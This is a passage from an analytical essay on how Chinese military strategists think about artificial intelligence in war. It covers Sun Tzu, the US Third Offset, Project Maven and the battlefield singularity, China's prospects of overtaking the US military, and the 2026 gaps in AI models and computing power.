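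Jia Yushu (2020), of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, attacks this habit in *People and Equipment in Modernized War*. Jia accepts that "people decide" may be true as abstract philosophy but thinks it can become laughable in concrete cases, where one has to ask which people. Jia complains that most Chinese who use dialectics treat its principles as sacred dogma rather than as a method.

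### Sun Tzu and the computer

Sun Tzu advised rulers to calculate their chances in the ancestral temple before going to war (庙算), by comparing the two sides on seven questions, such as which ruler has the people's support, which general is more able and whose troops are better trained. Computer wargames are the obvious modern equivalent, and Deng expects future wars to begin in the laboratory. Yang Yaohui wants cloud computing to bring "ingenious calculation" (妙算, pronounced the same as 庙算) to every part of a force. This is a considerable change, because Yang is applying calculation to units already in combat, while Sun Tzu meant it to help a ruler decide whether to go to war.

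In the same chapter, Sun Tzu calls war a matter of deception, so a ruler's calculation may rest on what the enemy wants him to believe. The American naval writer Tangredi (2021) starts from this line in *Sun Tzu Versus AI* and argues that commercial AI often cannot cope with deliberately false data. He wants the US military to invest in sensors that can handle such data and to rebuild its AI to military standards. Skeptics of military AI can therefore use Sun Tzu as readily as its promoters can.

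PLA authors also quote Sun Tzu's advice to know the enemy and know yourself. He promised that a commander who did both would never be in peril, but he did not promise victory. AI could help by processing more data about both sides, but Kania points out that an army struggles to assemble complete data even on itself and knows less about its opponent.

Sun Tzu used a simple kind of pattern recognition. He wrote that an enemy who is near but quiet is relying on a strong position, and that one who issues challenges from far away wants you to advance. Ni Zhixiang and Li Zhihua quoted these signs in *PLA Daily* (2020) and argued that no technology will ever make war completely transparent.

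The boldest claims for AI draw on Sun Tzu's ideal of subduing the enemy without fighting (不战而屈人之兵). Qi Jianguo wrote on the same newspaper page as Ni and Li that whoever controls the opponent's cognition can win without fighting. Qi wants the PLA to study its opponents' culture and their commanders' character and psychology, and to combine physical attacks with psychological ones.

Qi's starting point is reasonable even without the quotation. Leaders decide when to stop fighting, so changing their minds can end a war. But he gives no example of AI doing this and does not explain how it would. Sun Tzu's phrase also makes it easy to overlook the difference between misleading an officer and persuading a government to give up. Sun Tzu ranked a bloodless victory above all others, but that is not evidence that computers have made one more likely. Much of Qi's article is about how to fight, through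 instant attacks and winning the first battle.

Qi's more practical advice is that commanders should give their forces written lists of tasks, targets and restrictions, including how much damage to do and what not to attack. A list might allow a strike on a radar but forbid one on the power station beside it. This advice doesn't depend on ancient texts, and it would be sensible for any army, especially one that uses autonomous weapons.

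In *PLA Daily* in June 2020, Liu Yuanyuan suggested a more careful way to use old stratagems. The ancient general Tian Dan terrified an enemy army with a charge of burning oxen, but when Shao Qing copied him, the oxen fled from the enemy's arrows into Shao's own lines. Liu concluded that commanders must first check whether their circumstances match those of the original, and should also update the method. Where an army once hid its intentions by moving troops back and forth, it might now feed false signals to radars and computer networks.

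### Insight or idiom

Kania suggests that the PLA could be the first to develop new concepts for using AI in war, and she cites the Soviet Union as a precedent. The United States led in information technology in the late twentieth century, but Soviet theorists were the first to see how it would transform warfare. They described a "reconnaissance-strike complex", which would connect sensors to long-range precision weapons so that an army could quickly find and destroy targets far behind the front. Kania partly credits a "holistic, dialectical cognitive style", which she contrasts with a more analytical American one, and she thinks the PLA has a similar style. She adds that the belief that technology determines tactics may make the PLA more willing to experiment.

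This is plausible, because a theorist who has learned to expect sudden jumps will look for them. But such a theorist will also predict some that never happen, which is the danger behind Takagi's question of whether the PLA overestimates AI. The Soviet success is also a single case, and it may have a simpler explanation. The new American weapons threatened Soviet forces in particular, so Soviet officers had good reason to study them closely.

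Comparing China with Russia helps test how much Marxism shapes Chinese views of AI in war, because Russian military theory has the same Marxist roots. Puranen and Kukkola found that Chinese authors expect AI to transform warfare, while Russian authors usually treat it as a powerful tool within existing ideas. They suggest that China's position as a rising power may explain its greater optimism. The comparison is imperfect because Russian theorists gave up much of the Marxist explanation of war after the Soviet Union collapsed. But PLA authors who share a political education also disagree. In 2019, Wang Ke and his colleagues treated warfare with AI as an advanced stage of informatized warfare, while Li Minghai predicted that an "algorithm game" would decide wars.

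There is good evidence that the Party requires some of this philosophical language. Qi begins by naming Xi Jinping's military thought as the fundamental guide to new ideas about fighting. But PLA authors also borrow prestige from sources the Party doesn't require. In an article printed beside Qi's, Zhang Xicheng cites Gödel's theorem to warn armies against leaving their assumptions unquestioned, though the theorem is about the limits of formal proof in mathematics and has nothing to do with armies. Zhang makes the point much better with the example of British merchant ships in the Second World War. Their anti-aircraft guns rarely shot anything down, but attackers sank only 10 per cent of the ships that had guns, against 25 per cent of those without.

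Hu Jian, who had long worked on PLA exercises, complained in *PLA Daily* in 2019 that the army had adopted foreign theories uncritically and produced some academic "garbage". He described exercises in which attackers struggled to break a brigade's defence. The defenders told him they could win even if they lost their command post, because their battalions could coordinate without it. Striking a few key nodes did not work on a brigade, though it might paralyse a country's armed forces. Hu wanted theorists to check each new idea against the PLA's own equipment, organization and command system.

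Hu's advice is close to the test that Wang and his colleagues proposed on the same newspaper page. Dialectics is probably most useful here, as a reminder that a new weapon changes little until armies reorganize around it and that the enemy will respond. But other traditions teach the same lessons. Jia and Wang asked similar questions with the help of an American economist, and Chinese strategists of the 1980s and 1990s learned about the last military revolution from American studies as well as Soviet ones.

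Kania's suggestion would be much stronger if the PLA had developed an important concept for AI in war before the Americans did. In 2017 she expected Chinese thinking to diverge from American thinking eventually, but found that careful study of US military plans had shaped it at the start.

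## What Chinese strategists took from the United States

On 28 January 2016, seven weeks before Chen Hanghui's article on the battlefield singularity, Pang Hongliang published "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn" in *PLA Daily*. Kania cites it in her 2017 essay for The Strategy Bridge to show that early PLA thinking on AI drew on a close study of American defence plans, above all the Third Offset. But Pang had written a book on intelligentized war in the early 2000s, about a decade before the Third Offset. Pang's work is therefore evidence both for and against the view that the PLA took its ideas from the Pentagon.

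### The Third Offset

An offset strategy is an attempt to counter a rival's strength by competing in a different field. In the 1950s, the United States relied on tactical nuclear weapons to counter the Soviet Union's larger armies. In the 1970s, after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons, the United States turned to precision-guided weapons and stealth. By 2014, China and Russia had precision weapons too, and that November Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for a new advantage. Lange (2016) explains in *3rd Offset Strategy 101*, an official guide for lay readers, that such a strategy is part of long-term competition in peacetime.

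*Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler, 2016) lists five "building blocks" that Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set out. The examples given with them here are hypothetical.

| Building block | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomous deep-learning systems | Software blocks a cyberattack before an operator could react |
| Human-machine collaboration | A program compares three plans and a commander picks one |
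| Assisted human operations | A soldier's headset marks where friendly troops are |
| Advanced human-machine combat teaming | A pilot directs several drones |
| Network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons | A missile still finds its target after the enemy jams its navigation |

People still have an important role in most of these, and American officials called the pairing of person and machine a "centaur". But Sadler, a US Navy captain, wrote that staying inside an enemy's OODA loop would require machines that engage targets at increasing speed, which reduces direct human control. He warned of a "new fog of war" caused by uncertainty about how a learning machine is programmed. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng described a very similar "artificial intelligence fog" in 2025.

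The programme worried Chinese officers a great deal, but it was small. Sadler reports that the Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for it in 2017, about 0.6 per cent of the defence budget. Some Americans also doubted that it would work. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) objected that the United States might have no lasting advantage in AI and autonomy.

### How PLA authors read it

Chinese authors began commenting on Hagel's plan within days, and some criticized it. *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (Wood, 2016) surveys their reactions. Wang Peng and Shao Dan, who taught at air force institutions, thought that the plan's cost meant it would need broad political support, and that the United States would struggle to keep a lead because technology spreads so easily. Ye Jianjun, a professor at a PLA academy, called the plan "Cold War thinking". Three researchers at a state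 missile company saw electronic warfare as its core. They noted that Russian jamming of Ukrainian satellite navigation had pushed the Americans towards more intelligent systems, which could keep working without a satellite signal.

*A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, by Fan Gaoyue, reports that some Chinese analysts thought Washington wanted to lure China and Russia into an arms race, as many of them believe it had done to the Soviet Union. Some called the strategy a hoax to hide American weakness, while a third group saw it as a real attempt to regain technological superiority. An army that suspects a trap should avoid matching the programme, but if it believes in the technology, it needs to respond without delay.

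The PLA mostly acted as if the technology were real. Kania found that its officers and academics expected AI to matter most in unmanned weapons, support for command decisions, and extending human stamina, skill and intellect. These closely match combat teaming, human-machine collaboration and assisted human operations, three of Work's building blocks. In an October 2018 *PLA Daily* commentary, which Kania (2019) cited in testimony, Lu Zhisheng called cooperation between people and machines the typical style of intelligentized operations.

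Fear of falling behind again explains much of this attention. In 1991 Iraq had a large army with many Soviet and Chinese weapons, and the American-led coalition destroyed much of it from distances at which the Iraqis could hardly fire back. The PLA, which used similar equipment, then spent decades trying to catch up in information technology. Kania reports that the PLA feared another "generational gap" and even a "technological surprise attack". Li Minghai, writing in the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, also called the US military the front-runner in intelligentized war and warned that an army that misjudges the direction of technology risks a crisis of national security.

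Li's wording also shows how PLA authors adapted what they read. Li fitted the Third Offset into the PLA's division of history into informatized and intelligentized war, which the Pentagon did not use. The American programme then served as proof that the PLA's scheme was right.

### Deep Green and the commander's computer

PLA researchers also studied American projects that the Pentagon had abandoned. DARPA's Deep Green, from the 2000s, was meant to help an army commander plan ahead during a battle. The commander would sketch a plan on a map, and software would turn the sketch into detailed instructions. A fast simulator would then play the plan out against many possible enemy responses, producing a tree of possible futures. As reports came in, another program would estimate which branches had become more likely and warn the commander about upcoming decisions.

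The programme ended without producing the machine its designers had imagined for commanders. Hu Xiaofeng, the PLA's leading designer of computer wargames, still analysed it at length in a July 2016 lecture on making command systems intelligent.

AlphaGo's victory four months earlier probably renewed interest in Deep Green. If each side has five options at each of six decision points, Deep Green's tree grows to about 244 million possible futures. If software could keep only the two best options for each side at every point, 4,096 would remain. AlphaGo had shown that a neural network could do this kind of pruning in Go, which has far too many sequences of moves to check. A wargame designer could reasonably hope that the same method would supply the pruning Deep Green had lacked.

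The hope depends on an accurate simulator, and this dependence is the usual weakness of comparisons between Go and war. If the simulator wrongly treats a night crossing as impossible, the program will discard any scenario in which the enemy crosses at night.

Hu's interest in Deep Green is good evidence of American influence, but it doesn't fit the idea that the PLA copied whatever the Pentagon was doing at the time. He went back to a discontinued project because it dealt with a problem he had worked on for years.

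### Project Maven

On 26 April 2017, Work signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), the memorandum that created Project Maven. He wrote that the department had to use AI more effectively to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", and that it had to move much faster.

Maven's task was much more modest than its official name suggests. American drones were recording more video than people could watch. For example, 50 drones that each film for 20 hours a day produce 1,000 hours of footage daily, which 125 analysts would need eight hours each to watch once. General Jack Shanahan, who ran the project, said in Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* that hiring 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor affordable. If software could safely discard nine-tenths of the footage in the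 example, 13 analysts could watch the rest.

People labelled at least four million images of warships and other military objects to train the software, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The project later grew into the Maven Smart System, which by 2026 could combine more than 150 sources of data. It marks possible targets in yellow and uses blue for friendly forces and places that must not be attacked. Once a person decides to fire, the system can send that decision straight to a weapon.

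Chinese authors took up the term "algorithmic warfare", which they translate as 算法战, along with the technology. Li Minghai predicted 21 months after Work's memorandum that an "algorithm game" would decide wars. His phrase comes from game theory, so he may not have taken it from Maven. He also imagined a duel between whole military systems, which is much larger in scale than the American team's effort to find vehicles in video.

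Chinese academics have also studied the institutions that followed Maven. *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao, 2024), a study of AI in American military strategy, describes the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 under Shanahan. The center was supposed to pool data and give the whole department common tools. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it with other offices under a chief digital and AI officer. The center's experience may be a more useful lesson for the PLA than Maven, since Zhang Xicheng still complained in November 2026 that data did not flow between its units' new machines.

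### Hyperwar and the singularity

The American idea closest to the battlefield singularity is hyperwar. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, introduced it in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in July 2017. Their 2018 follow-up, *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, defines hyperwar more by its speed than by autonomous weapons. AI would accelerate everything from intelligence analysis to the final action, though people might still take part in some decisions.

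Chen's article appeared 16 months before Allen and Husain's article on hyperwar, so he cannot have taken his idea from them. In the translation Scharre gives, Chen wrote that the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines".

But Americans had published the main parts of the argument long before Chen. In 2001 Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer, wrote in the army journal *Parameters* that future military systems would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, in surroundings too complex for them to understand. In a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force predicted that people would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Chen used the same phrase in Chinese seven years later. The OODA loop is also an American idea, and American writers made the technological singularity famous.

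The four versions agree about the cause and differ most in what they recommend.

| | What people cannot keep up with | What people still do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 2001 | Speed, numbers and complexity | Have little direct control | None that he thought likely to prevent it |
| Chen, 2016 | The tempo of combat | Plan, supervise and keep final authority | Change the commander's role |
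| Allen and Husain, 2017–18 | A faster cycle from detection to action | Take part in some decisions | Develop and buy technology faster |
| Scharre, 2023–25 | The speed and scale of coordinated machines | Set goals, but may lose control of escalation | Keep human control and look for ways to stop |

Chen, Allen and Husain focus mainly on how an army can succeed in very fast wars. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, worries more about whether anyone could end one. In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he compared the danger to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse within minutes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, but armies have no referee who can suspend a war. Scharre expects the change to take decades. He also quoted Work's question about what the United States should do if its competitors' "Terminators" made bad decisions but made them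 faster.

Work, the main architect of the Third Offset, was also troubled by the pressure Chen described, as his question shows. His question and Chen's argument both assume that a fast bad decision is better than a slow good one, which is doubtful outside tasks such as missile defence.

American writers have since adopted the Chinese term "battlefield singularity". Kania used it as the title of her 2017 report, for which Scharre wrote the preface, and by 2025 Scharre was using it to describe his own fears about both American and Chinese forces. English-speaking readers may therefore think the argument behind the term is distinctively Chinese, although it is a largely American argument that a Chinese officer repackaged.

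### From American plans to the war in Iran

The term "Third Offset" faded from use after 2017, but Chinese authors kept studying the programmes that succeeded it. *The Adjustment of U.S. Military Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), a Chinese journal article, treats the Pentagon's newest AI strategy, which merged earlier plans for AI and data, as a milestone. It recommends the strategy as a reference for China's own military intelligentization but warns that the US strategy will intensify the arms race.

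Liu and Li attribute American policy partly to a traditional belief that technology wins wars. The PLA has a similar belief, expressed in the saying that technology determines tactics. Liu and Li also describe states as competing for intelligence superiority, a Chinese concept that the Pentagon does not use. Like Li Minghai, they restate American documents in the terms of Chinese theory and then treat those documents as confirming the theory.

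In April 2026 PLA Daily published a commentary on the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which Liu Zhen reported on in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military, PLA Daily says*. The commentary called the campaign a "turning point" and the first time that armed forces had used AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning attacks and assessing the results. It called AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare and urged the PLA to turn the technology into combat power quickly.

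The campaign is better evidence than a strategy document or a board game, because it shows AI working under combat conditions. But it doesn't show how much AI contributed. Two of the world's best-equipped air forces were attacking a country with much older aircraft, and would have had a large advantage without AI. A useful comparison would require an estimate of how many targets their staffs could have found and struck in the same time by older methods.

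The commentary also supports Chen less than its language suggests. Analysing, identifying, planning and assessing are mostly staff work, and an army can automate all of them while an officer still approves each strike. Most of the commentary's advice to the PLA is about situational awareness, such as using systems to recognize and track targets, warn of threats and predict the enemy's intentions. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, who see AI as an improvement to informatized warfare, could accept nearly all of this advice.

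### Borrowed or home-grown?

The evidence for borrowing is strongest for vocabulary and mechanism. PLA authors cite American programmes by name, measure speed with the OODA loop, which an American colonel devised, and translate American terms for the human role. Hu Jian's 2019 complaint about uncritical borrowing from foreign theories also suggests that borrowing took place. Rong and Hu's article on AGI relies on foreign sources too, but it draws on scientists and a historian rather than the Pentagon.

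Pang's early book is the best evidence that Chinese strategists developed their ideas about intelligentized war independently. It shows that at least one Chinese officer thought the subject worth a book when American officials were still preoccupied with networks and precision weapons. But Pang may still have drawn on American ideas. Adams had published his article by then, the United States had begun firing missiles from Predator drones in 2001, and PLA theorists were studying every American war closely.

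Chinese research on AI itself goes back further. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania traces some of the PLA's current work to the 863 Plan, a state programme that supported early AI research from the late 1980s. The scientists who proposed the programme in 1986 were responding partly to President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space.

American plans probably did more to make intelligentization a priority for the PLA than to introduce the idea. The PLA wrote "informatized" war into its basic strategic guideline in 2004, 13 years after the Gulf War. Intelligentization was still marginal in Chinese military texts in 2013, but a Party congress endorsed it in October 2017, less than three years after Hagel's speech. The National Interest's *China May Soon Surpass America on the Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* names two triggers for the PLA's predictions of a new kind of war,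 the Third Offset and AlphaGo. Their effects are hard to separate. Pang's 2016 article appeared before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so the match did not start the PLA's interest, but it convinced many more people that the technology worked.

Chinese authors also added ideas that have no close equivalents in the Third Offset, including intelligence superiority, a scheme of successive stages of war, and the hope of using algorithms to control escalation. Wood pointed out that China did not simply copy American strategy, because it also built weapons such as anti-ship ballistic missiles to undercut American strengths. Kania expected the PLA to emphasize AI that supports command more than the Americans did, partly because its generals like to centralize decisions. The Americans had studied in Deep Green how AI could support command, but the PLA had stronger reasons of its own to return to the problem.

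### How each side became the other's evidence

China also influenced the United States. The Pentagon began the Third Offset because Chinese and Russian weapons were eroding its advantage. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) discusses a later report in which Work and Greg Grant recast the American plan as a way to disrupt China's own decades-long offset strategy. By this account, the Third Offset that Chinese officers studied was a response to their own army.

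Kania writes that early American steps in 2016 towards a national AI strategy heightened Beijing's fear of falling behind. China published its own AI plan in 2017, and American alarm about China then helped produce the American AI Initiative of February 2019. Liu and Li report that Americans see China's progress in AI as close to a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. They conclude that China should prepare. Ding and Jiang also treat American military AI as a reason for China to strengthen its own. RAND (2026) found that the PLA still defines success as matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century.

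Small misjudgments can add up in such an exchange. Suppose each side wants only to match the other's spending on military AI but overestimates it by 10 per cent. If one spends 100, the other spends 110, and the first raises its spending to 121. After eight responses, four by each side, spending has more than doubled.

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" because AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of American defence spending. He calls the rivalry an "adoption competition", which will be won by the military that learns to use the technology best. But the two countries' warnings about AI can distort judgment even when they don't raise budgets. When a Chinese author cites the Pentagon to show that intelligentized war is coming, and an American official cites that author to show that China believes it, they add urgency but no new evidence about what AI can do in combat.

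## Whether AI lets China overtake the US military

Chinese officers studied American programmes mainly to catch up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission in 2017, thought AI might also put the PLA ahead. Cheung, in *The Cult of Innovation and the Transformation of Chinese Military Power*, describes him as a soldier-scientist with a doctorate in physics and expertise in high-power microwaves. A 2016 reform moved his organization out of the PLA's armaments department and put it directly under the Central Military Commission.

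### Overtaking on the bend

Liu called the opportunity 弯道超车, "overtaking on the bend". The metaphor is of a slower car that can't pass on a straight road but may be able to on a bend. Kania quotes Liu warning that "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" and telling the PLA to seize this chance when a disruptive technology appears.

*The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, explains why the idea appeals to the PLA. After the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in the 1960s, China equipped its forces by importing and copying foreign weapons. By the time it had copied one weapon, the leading countries had often moved on to the next. Chai and Hsieh see no chance for the PLA to overtake its rivals in mature fields such as mechanical engineering, electronics and systems integration. Military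 AI, however, was still at an early stage, so China could start at about the same time as its rivals.

A new form of war could help the follower because the leader's old equipment loses value and the leader may keep spending money on it anyway. Suppose the leader has a military strength of 100 and the follower 40. If a new technology cuts the value of existing equipment by four-fifths, their strengths fall to 20 and 8. The gap shrinks from 60 to 12, but the follower is still behind. If the follower then adds 30 a year in new equipment, while the leader adds only 20 because its aircraft carriers and crewed planes use up the rest of its budget, the follower is ahead by 68 to 60 after two years. If the leader also adds 30 a year, the follower never passes it.

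Britain faced this problem in 1906, when it launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that it devalued Britain's own large fleet of older ones. This put Germany in a much better position to compete. But Britain was willing to replace its fleet, and it still had more of the new battleships than Germany when war came in 1914.

Liu's argument therefore depends on the Americans changing more slowly than the PLA. They may, since pilots and shipbuilders have good reasons to defend what they do. But the PLA now has three aircraft carriers of its own to protect, and Cheung describes its culture as deeply conservative, insular and resistant to change. Liu himself didn't want to abandon the older equipment. In a later interview that Chai and Hsieh quote, he said the PLA should build intelligentization on its existing mechanized and informatized forces and use it to improve both.

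### From trump cards to leadership

China was looking for a way around American strength before it became interested in AI. Kania traces the search to the 1990s, when the PLA began to develop "trump card" weapons (杀手锏) against weak points in the networks that connect American forces. The Chinese term alludes to a folktale in which a fighter uses such a weapon to trick and disable a stronger enemy. Jiang Zemin, who then chaired the Central Military Commission, wanted the weapons that "the enemy is most fearful of". A missile that can hit an aircraft carrier is a good example, because it lets China threaten American carriers without building an equal fleet.

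AI can also produce trump cards. Kania suggests, for example, that the PLA might use drone swarms to overwhelm a carrier's defences. In 2017 she also saw signs of a more ambitious aim, to lead in technologies where the United States had no decisive advantage. That ambition was still evident in September 2025, when a military expert told the *Global Times* that the PLA must actively lead the development of military AI as well as adapt to it.

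Leading in military AI is harder to plan for than building a trump-card weapon. Engineers designing an anti-ship missile can study the carrier's size, speed and defences, and they know what success would look like. An army that wants to lead has to guess which uses of AI will matter in a war nobody has fought, and it has to run the failed experiments that a follower could learn from by watching. Xi Jinping seems to recognize the problem. Cheung quotes him asking for tolerance of failure and complaining that China lacks world-class scientists. But as Cheung points out, Xi also demands unquestioned loyalty to the Party, which may discourage the creative thinking he wants.

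### What Chinese specialists doubt

The best evidence that China can't easily use AI to overtake the US military comes from Chinese specialists, whose doubts Bresnick collected for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He searched a Chinese database for articles that paired AI with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, read the 130 relevant ones and recorded the problems described in 59 of them. Because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career, he also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness. Someone who calls for better sensors, for example, presumably thinks the current ones are inadequate.

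Most of these authors believed that the United States was ahead in military AI, while many American experts feared the opposite. Authors from a laboratory at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military use of AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an exaggeration. Other complaints were more specific:

- Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitizes it.
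- Parts of the PLA depend on old data links that are expensive and fragile, and often can't send information to a processing centre in real time.
- Developers build intelligent equipment without enough common standards, so different systems may not work together.
- A senior figure in the sensor industry judged that China makes many kinds of sensor, but of much lower quality than the best foreign ones.

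These complaints weaken the leapfrog argument because, as Jia and Wang pointed out, AI relies on the sensors and networks of informatized forces. Software also can't learn from records, such as ship's logs, that haven't been digitized. Older American investments in sensors and networks therefore keep their value, and AI could even make America's better sensors and data links more valuable.

The study can't show how common such pessimism was, because Bresnick concentrated on articles that discussed barriers. Their authors may also not have known about secret projects, and nearly all of them wrote before October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Some of the problems, including unreliable AI and systems that don't work together, also affect the US military, so they slow both sides.

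### The previous leap

The PLA has tried to leap ahead before. In his report to the 2002 Party congress, Jiang Zemin told it to achieve "leapfrog development" by completing mechanization and informatization together. Information technology was supposed to let it skip part of the long process the US military had gone through. In 2007 his successor, Hu Jintao, described mechanization as the foundation and informatization as the guide.

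In November 2020, eighteen years after Jiang's report, a defence ministry spokesman announced that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made major progress in informatization, the newer stage. Chai and Hsieh add that he did not say whether the PLA had combined the two. Over those eighteen years the PLA had become far stronger, with modern missiles, ships and satellites. It had caught up with the United States in many areas but had not overtaken it overall.

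The leap has better prospects this time in one respect, because the United States had an uncontested early lead in information technology, whereas Kania found China near the front in AI by 2017. But connecting old and new equipment and teaching units to use it was the slow part of the previous leap, and much of that work remains. Chai and Hsieh think AI could help with it, for example by giving older vehicles a better picture of the battlefield. That would speed up modernization, though the Americans can improve their older vehicles in the same way.

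### Models, computing power and distillation in late 2026

Chinese companies now make some of the world's best AI models, but estimates of how far they trail American companies vary. Epoch AI, a research group, and CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, measure the gap in months. Bloomberg Intelligence, whose figures appear in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), measure it as a percentage of performance.

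| Period | Source | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 per cent |
| October 2026 | China Daily | About 3 per cent |

The percentages and the months can both be right. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on its capabilities index. That is about 5 per cent of the 152 points that one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores, but it also represents four months of progress and is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

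The strongest evidence that China had caught up came in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But the results were mixed even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 19 where K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and only 12 where it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

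K3 did worse at finding ways to exploit software flaws, a skill with military uses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported a large gap, but CAISI based K3's score on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A Chinese assessment, Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), had found in June that Chinese models were strong on cost and Chinese-language work but less reliable on long tasks involving many tools. It estimated that complex coding agents would need another one to two years to catch up. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the overall gap could reach nine months.

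The gap in computing power is probably wider. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that in early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and both countries have built many more since. In 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence still described American companies as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips and Chinese companies as relying on more efficient methods.

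Computing power also limits how much an army can use a model. If two armies have equally good planning software but one has five times the computing power, that army can test 500 plans in the time the other tests 100. If the second army's software becomes efficient enough to need only half as much computing for each plan, it can test 200, which is still less than half as many as the first.

The US and Chinese governments disagree about how Chinese AI companies got so close to their American rivals. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that three US security agencies had accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials defended distillation in July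 as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploiting software. One plausible reason is that American models often refuse such requests, so their outputs contain few examples to learn from. If distillation is the main cause of China's progress, Chinese companies need a leader to learn from and should fall further behind as American companies block the practice. If the gap doesn't widen even so, the American explanation will look much weaker.

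### From a good model to a better army

China might gain a lead in military AI without having the best models, and having them would not guarantee that lead, because each military also needs time to put a model into service. Suppose a Chinese company matches an American model seven months after it appears. If the PLA needs 24 months to test the model, connect it to its weapons and train its officers, while the US military needs 36, the PLA finishes five months earlier. If both need 36 months, the PLA finishes seven months later.

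China's system might let it adopt AI faster than the United States. Kania thought that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which connects private companies, universities and the armed forces, could give the PLA easier access to commercial AI than the Pentagon had. But American forces used AI throughout their 2026 campaign against Iran, while the PLA has not fought a war since 1979. Moonshot also planned to let anyone download its K3 model, so K3 would give the PLA no exclusive advantage.

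Chai and Hsieh concluded in 2024 that China could not soon reverse its disadvantage in military AI. They thought it could compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of combat or by combining existing equipment in new ways. This is closer to the old search for trump cards than to Liu's leap. China's official targets also treat leading in AI and leading in military power as separate goals. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but Xi's goal of a world-class military is set for 2050.

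### What would count as overtaking

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* proposes a test for a Chinese lead in AI models: whether a Chinese company reaches first place on a major leaderboard and stays there long enough to change perceptions. A military test would have to specify a task and the conditions, such as whether the PLA can find and hit moving ships more reliably than American forces can, while the enemy jams its links and uses decoys. Outsiders are unlikely to see the results of realistic exercises, so they may not know whether China has overtaken the US until there is a war.

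Observers can look for signs of which military is ahead by watching which one copies the other. PLA authors still study American projects and campaigns for lessons about AI. If American officers began reorganizing their own units around methods the PLA had developed first, that would be good evidence that China had moved ahead. Reports of American alarm would be weaker evidence, since officials also use a rival's progress to argue for larger budgets.

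China could win the war it prepares for most, over Taiwan, without overtaking the US military as a whole. Keeping American carriers away from Taiwan would require superiority in only one region, close to China's own bases. To overtake the US military overall, China would also have to match its ability to fight thousands of kilometres from home, which takes bases, tankers, supply ships and allies. Better AI would help the PLA much more with the first task than with the second.

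## Whether general AI would give one state a decisive advantage: Chinese and Western arguments

Having better AI than its rivals does not necessarily let a country dominate them. Some Western authors think AGI would, because the first state to build it could turn a small lead into one that nobody could reverse. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that its holder could dominate all rivals. Chinese scholars and engineers have mostly replied that a lead in AI would not last, though some also fear what the United States might do with a temporary one.

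### From self-improving AI to military dominance

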